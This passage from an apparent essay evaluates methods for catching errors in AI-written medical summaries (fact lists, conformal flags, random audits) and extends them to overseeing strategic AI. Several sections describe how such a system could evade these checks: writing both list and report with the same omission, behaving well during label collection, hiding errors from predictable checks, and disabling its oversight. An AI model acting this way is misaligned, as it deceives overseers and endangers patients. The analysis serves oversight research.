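The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. The researchers also tested a single prompt that has a model list the facts, check them and score the note. When the model had room to reason and the researchers flagged every note that scored below 10 out of 10, this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the pipeline 45 cents, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a clinician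 can check one thing instead of rereading the note.

The last step of the pipeline, deciding which notes to flag, affects how many omissions are caught. In one comparison, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging notes that contained a low share of the listed facts caught 7.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts, and the first raised no more false alarms. One missing fact in a list of about 38 hardly changes the share. Complete notes averaged 95.3%, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

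How useful the flags are depends on how common omissions are. Suppose 10 of every 100 notes have an omission. The single prompt would flag about 4 of those 10 and about 6 of the 90 complete notes, so a clinician who followed up every flag would find an omission about two times in five. The remaining 6 incomplete notes would not be flagged, and she might read them less carefully as a result.

Both methods raised many more false alarms on real notes from commercial scribes. Among notes in which an earlier review had confirmed no errors, the pipeline flagged 22.4% and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those notes may have had omissions that the earlier review was too strict to count, so the true false-alarm rates are probably lower. With a new cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would have to choose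 its own cut-off in the same way.

The methods also depend on someone's view of what is important. A physician among the researchers reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical. All ten seemed clinically relevant, but the physician at first agreed that one was critical, and after considering more context agreed on six.

Fact lists work in the clinic because any competent reader can list what was said in a consultation. A list for a whole chart would be longer but similar. A list for an assessment that a new AI is safe would have to include everything that could make the conclusion wrong, and knowing what belongs on it is a large part of the expertise that the overseers lack.

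People could still use past mistakes to write a partial checklist of what a summary should cover. It might include whether any file name revealed that the model was being tested, or whether all the studies relied on the same theory. Airlines and surgeons use them this way, and checklists help even people who know more than whoever wrote them. But a checklist catches only the kinds of omission people already know about, and a superhuman system might leave out something no person would have thought to include.

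An AI could write the list instead. If a strategic system wrote both the list and the report, it could leave the same item out of both. The pipeline sensibly guards against this by never showing the note to the model that writes the list. A separate model would give better protection if it had different training and no contact with the system it was checking. It would also need a source the system hadn't written. For example, if an AI scribe left a symptom out of its note, any list a model made from the chart would omit it too.

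### Flags with a guaranteed error rate

A judge that flags doubtful sentences needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is too lenient, errors get through, and if it is too strict, the physician has to check nearly everything. *CARE* uses labelled examples to choose the cut-off and comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often it will fail.

For hallucinations, a model rates each sentence of the summary five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average is the sentence's support score. The software flags every sentence with a score at or below a cut-off λ. To choose λ, the researchers need *n* summaries in which they already know which sentences are hallucinations. They count a summary as a failure if at least one of its hallucinations goes unflagged, and write R(λ) for the share of the *n* summaries that fail. The software then picks the smallest λ for which

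n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the failure rate that the hospital will tolerate.

The left side is the number of failures plus one, divided by *n* + 1. This is the failure rate after adding one more summary and assuming it fails. With 99 labelled summaries and α set at 0.15, the software can accept up to 14 failures, because (14 + 1) / 100 = 0.15.

To see why this works, suppose the hospital could include the next patient's summary when choosing the cut-off, and chose one at which no more than 15 of the 100 summaries failed. If the new summary is the same sort of document as the other 99, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of failing is at most 15%. In reality, nobody has labelled the new summary yet, so the software counts it as a failure, which can only make the cut-off stricter.

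The guarantee is an average over many summaries, so the rate could still exceed 15% for a particular ward or type of patient. In tests on five collections of medical documents, between 5.7% and 12.8% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination. The software flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations. GPT-5 had labelled which sentences were hallucinated, but when two clinicians labelled 46 of the documents, the software had flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences they identified.

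Catching omissions takes more work. The software highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary, aiming to miss at most 15% of omissions on average. It highlighted 29% of the source for short consultations, but 62% and 66% for two collections of long hospital records.

In the longer of these collections, that came to 236 sentences per patient. A physician would need half an hour to review them at about 8 seconds each, roughly the pace of clinicians who tried the software. Even then, 94% of those records had at least one omission that the software didn't highlight. The physician might do better to spend that time reading the most recent notes.

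*CARE* tested an earlier version of the flags in 75 reviews by three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper. The clinicians looked for important content missing from AI summaries, with flags in 37 reviews and without them in 38. They found 50.4% of the omissions without flags, while the clinician or the software found 79.0% in the reviews with flags, which took no longer.

That result includes omissions that the software highlighted but the clinician ignored, so it is less impressive than it looks. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without the flags. The flags may have drawn clinicians' attention to more omissions without improving their edited summaries.

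The guarantee depends on new documents resembling the labelled ones. When the researchers chose the cut-off for hallucinations using shorter hospital records and applied it to longer ones, the failure rate rose to 17.5%, above the 15% limit. A hospital can deal with this by labelling new examples whenever its software or patient population changes.

For superhuman work, nobody may be able to label the examples. Developers could label easier tasks that people can check and apply the cut-off to harder ones, but it might not be reliable for tasks that people can't check. They could also have another AI do the labelling, but it might miss the same errors as the judge. When the researchers simulated labels that missed the same hallucinations as the judge, the failure rate rose to 27% in the collection with the longest records, although the software would still have reported meeting its target.

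A strategic system could do more damage by behaving well while people collected the labelled examples. If none of those summaries contained a hallucination, every cut-off would look safe, and the software would choose the lowest one, flagging only sentences that the judge had rated unsupported all five times. The system could later add hallucinations that looked partly supported, and the software would flag none of them.

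### Random audits

In an audit, a hospital picks a few summaries at random and has a physician compare each one with the whole chart, rather than checking every summary briefly. The hospital does this to find out whether the summarizer makes errors often enough to need fixing or replacing, not to correct every error.

Suppose a share *q* of summaries contains a serious error. A summary picked at random is free of such errors with probability 1 − q. If the hospital picks *n* summaries independently, all of them are free of errors with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one error is therefore

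1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 2% of summaries contain an error, 150 audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If only one summary in 10,000 contains an error, that chance falls to about 1.5%.

Finding no errors in 150 audits is good evidence that the error rate is below about 2%, but it provides very little evidence about rarer errors. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 summaries, a hospital would need about 30,000 audits. Reading the median emergency chart in Patterson and colleagues' study would take roughly four hours. At that rate, the audits would take 120,000 hours, or about sixty people working full time for a year.

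Epic says clinicians use its patient summaries over 16 million times a month, according to a news story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). If each use involved a different summary and only one in 10,000 had a dangerous error, there would still be about 1,600 dangerous summaries a month. A large vendor could pool audits from many hospitals and find such errors much sooner than any one hospital could.

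The formula also holds only if the auditor recognizes every error she sees. If she recognizes a share *r* of them, the probability of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ. An auditor who missed two thirds of the errors, as the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues did with faulty drafts, would have a 63% chance of finding one in 150 audits if 2% of summaries had an error, and would need about 450 audits to get back to 95%. An auditor with the full chart and several hours should do much better. But if no auditor can recognize a certain type of error, *r* is zero for that type, and more audits won't help find it.

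Random audits are unusually strong against strategic errors because the system can't predict which summaries will be checked. Suppose a strategic system writes 10,000 summaries and puts errors in 200 of them. It could keep those errors out of a predictable check. But if the auditor waits until all the summaries are finished and then draws 150 at random, each summary has a 1.5% chance of selection. The auditor then has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one summary with an error, even if the system confines the errors to night shifts, long charts or patients who can't speak.

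The system can still lower its chance of being caught by making fewer errors. With 10 errors among the 10,000 summaries, the auditor has about a 14% chance of drawing one, and with a single error only 1.5%. For ordinary summaries that is reasonable, because a system that can avoid detection only by making few errors does less harm. It is not enough when one error could cause a catastrophe, because an audit after the fact would probably miss that error and would come too late even if it found it.

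A hospital could audit risky summaries more often, for example by checking every summary of a patient who has taken blood thinners. This makes sense for unintentional errors, which are likely to be most harmful in those summaries. A strategic system that knew about the rule would put its errors in other summaries, so the hospital would still need to check a random sample of the rest.

A strategic system could also make its errors hard to recognize. This is difficult in a clinical summary, because the auditor can check it against the chart. It would be much easier in superhuman research, where an auditor might study a flawed argument for a month and find nothing wrong. Sampling at random would not help if auditors could not recognize the errors in the work they sampled.

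The audit also has to examine what the system actually did. A hospital can avoid the problem of models recognizing tests by auditing summaries that physicians have already received. Developers of more powerful systems can similarly audit records of past actions. But those records wouldn't show actions the system hasn't yet had the opportunity to take, such as disabling its own oversight once it controls enough computers, and these may be what worries developers most.

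### Combining the remedies

Some of these remedies can make up for each other's weaknesses. A hospital could use the summaries from its random audits as the labelled examples for its flags. It would draw these summaries secretly from real use, so a strategic system could not behave better on them alone. The system could still behave better whenever the hospital was collecting examples, so the hospital would have to keep drawing new ones at unpredictable times. Fact lists could also help auditors notice omissions, and the audits would show whether the links and flags were helping physicians catch errors.

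Combining remedies helps less when the work has no reference to check it against, because links, fact lists, labels and audits then all depend on what the same people, or the same AI, can recognize. If the reviewers all miss a flaw, adding more of these remedies won't reveal it.

| Remedy | If there is no reference | If errors are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Source links and quotations | Can show that cited evidence exists, but not that it justifies the conclusion | Stop invented quotations, but not misleading selections of true ones |
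| AI judges | Can find contradictions and errors that they know enough to recognize | Weak if the system can predict what they miss, especially omissions |
| Fact lists | Cover only what the author of the list thinks to include | Can work if the system controls neither the list nor the source |
| Flags with a guaranteed error rate | Lose the guarantee unless somebody can label similar examples correctly | Lose the guarantee if the system behaves differently once the examples are collected |
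| Secret random audits | Find only errors that the auditor can recognize | Work against frequent, recognizable errors wherever the system puts them, but not against rare catastrophic ones |
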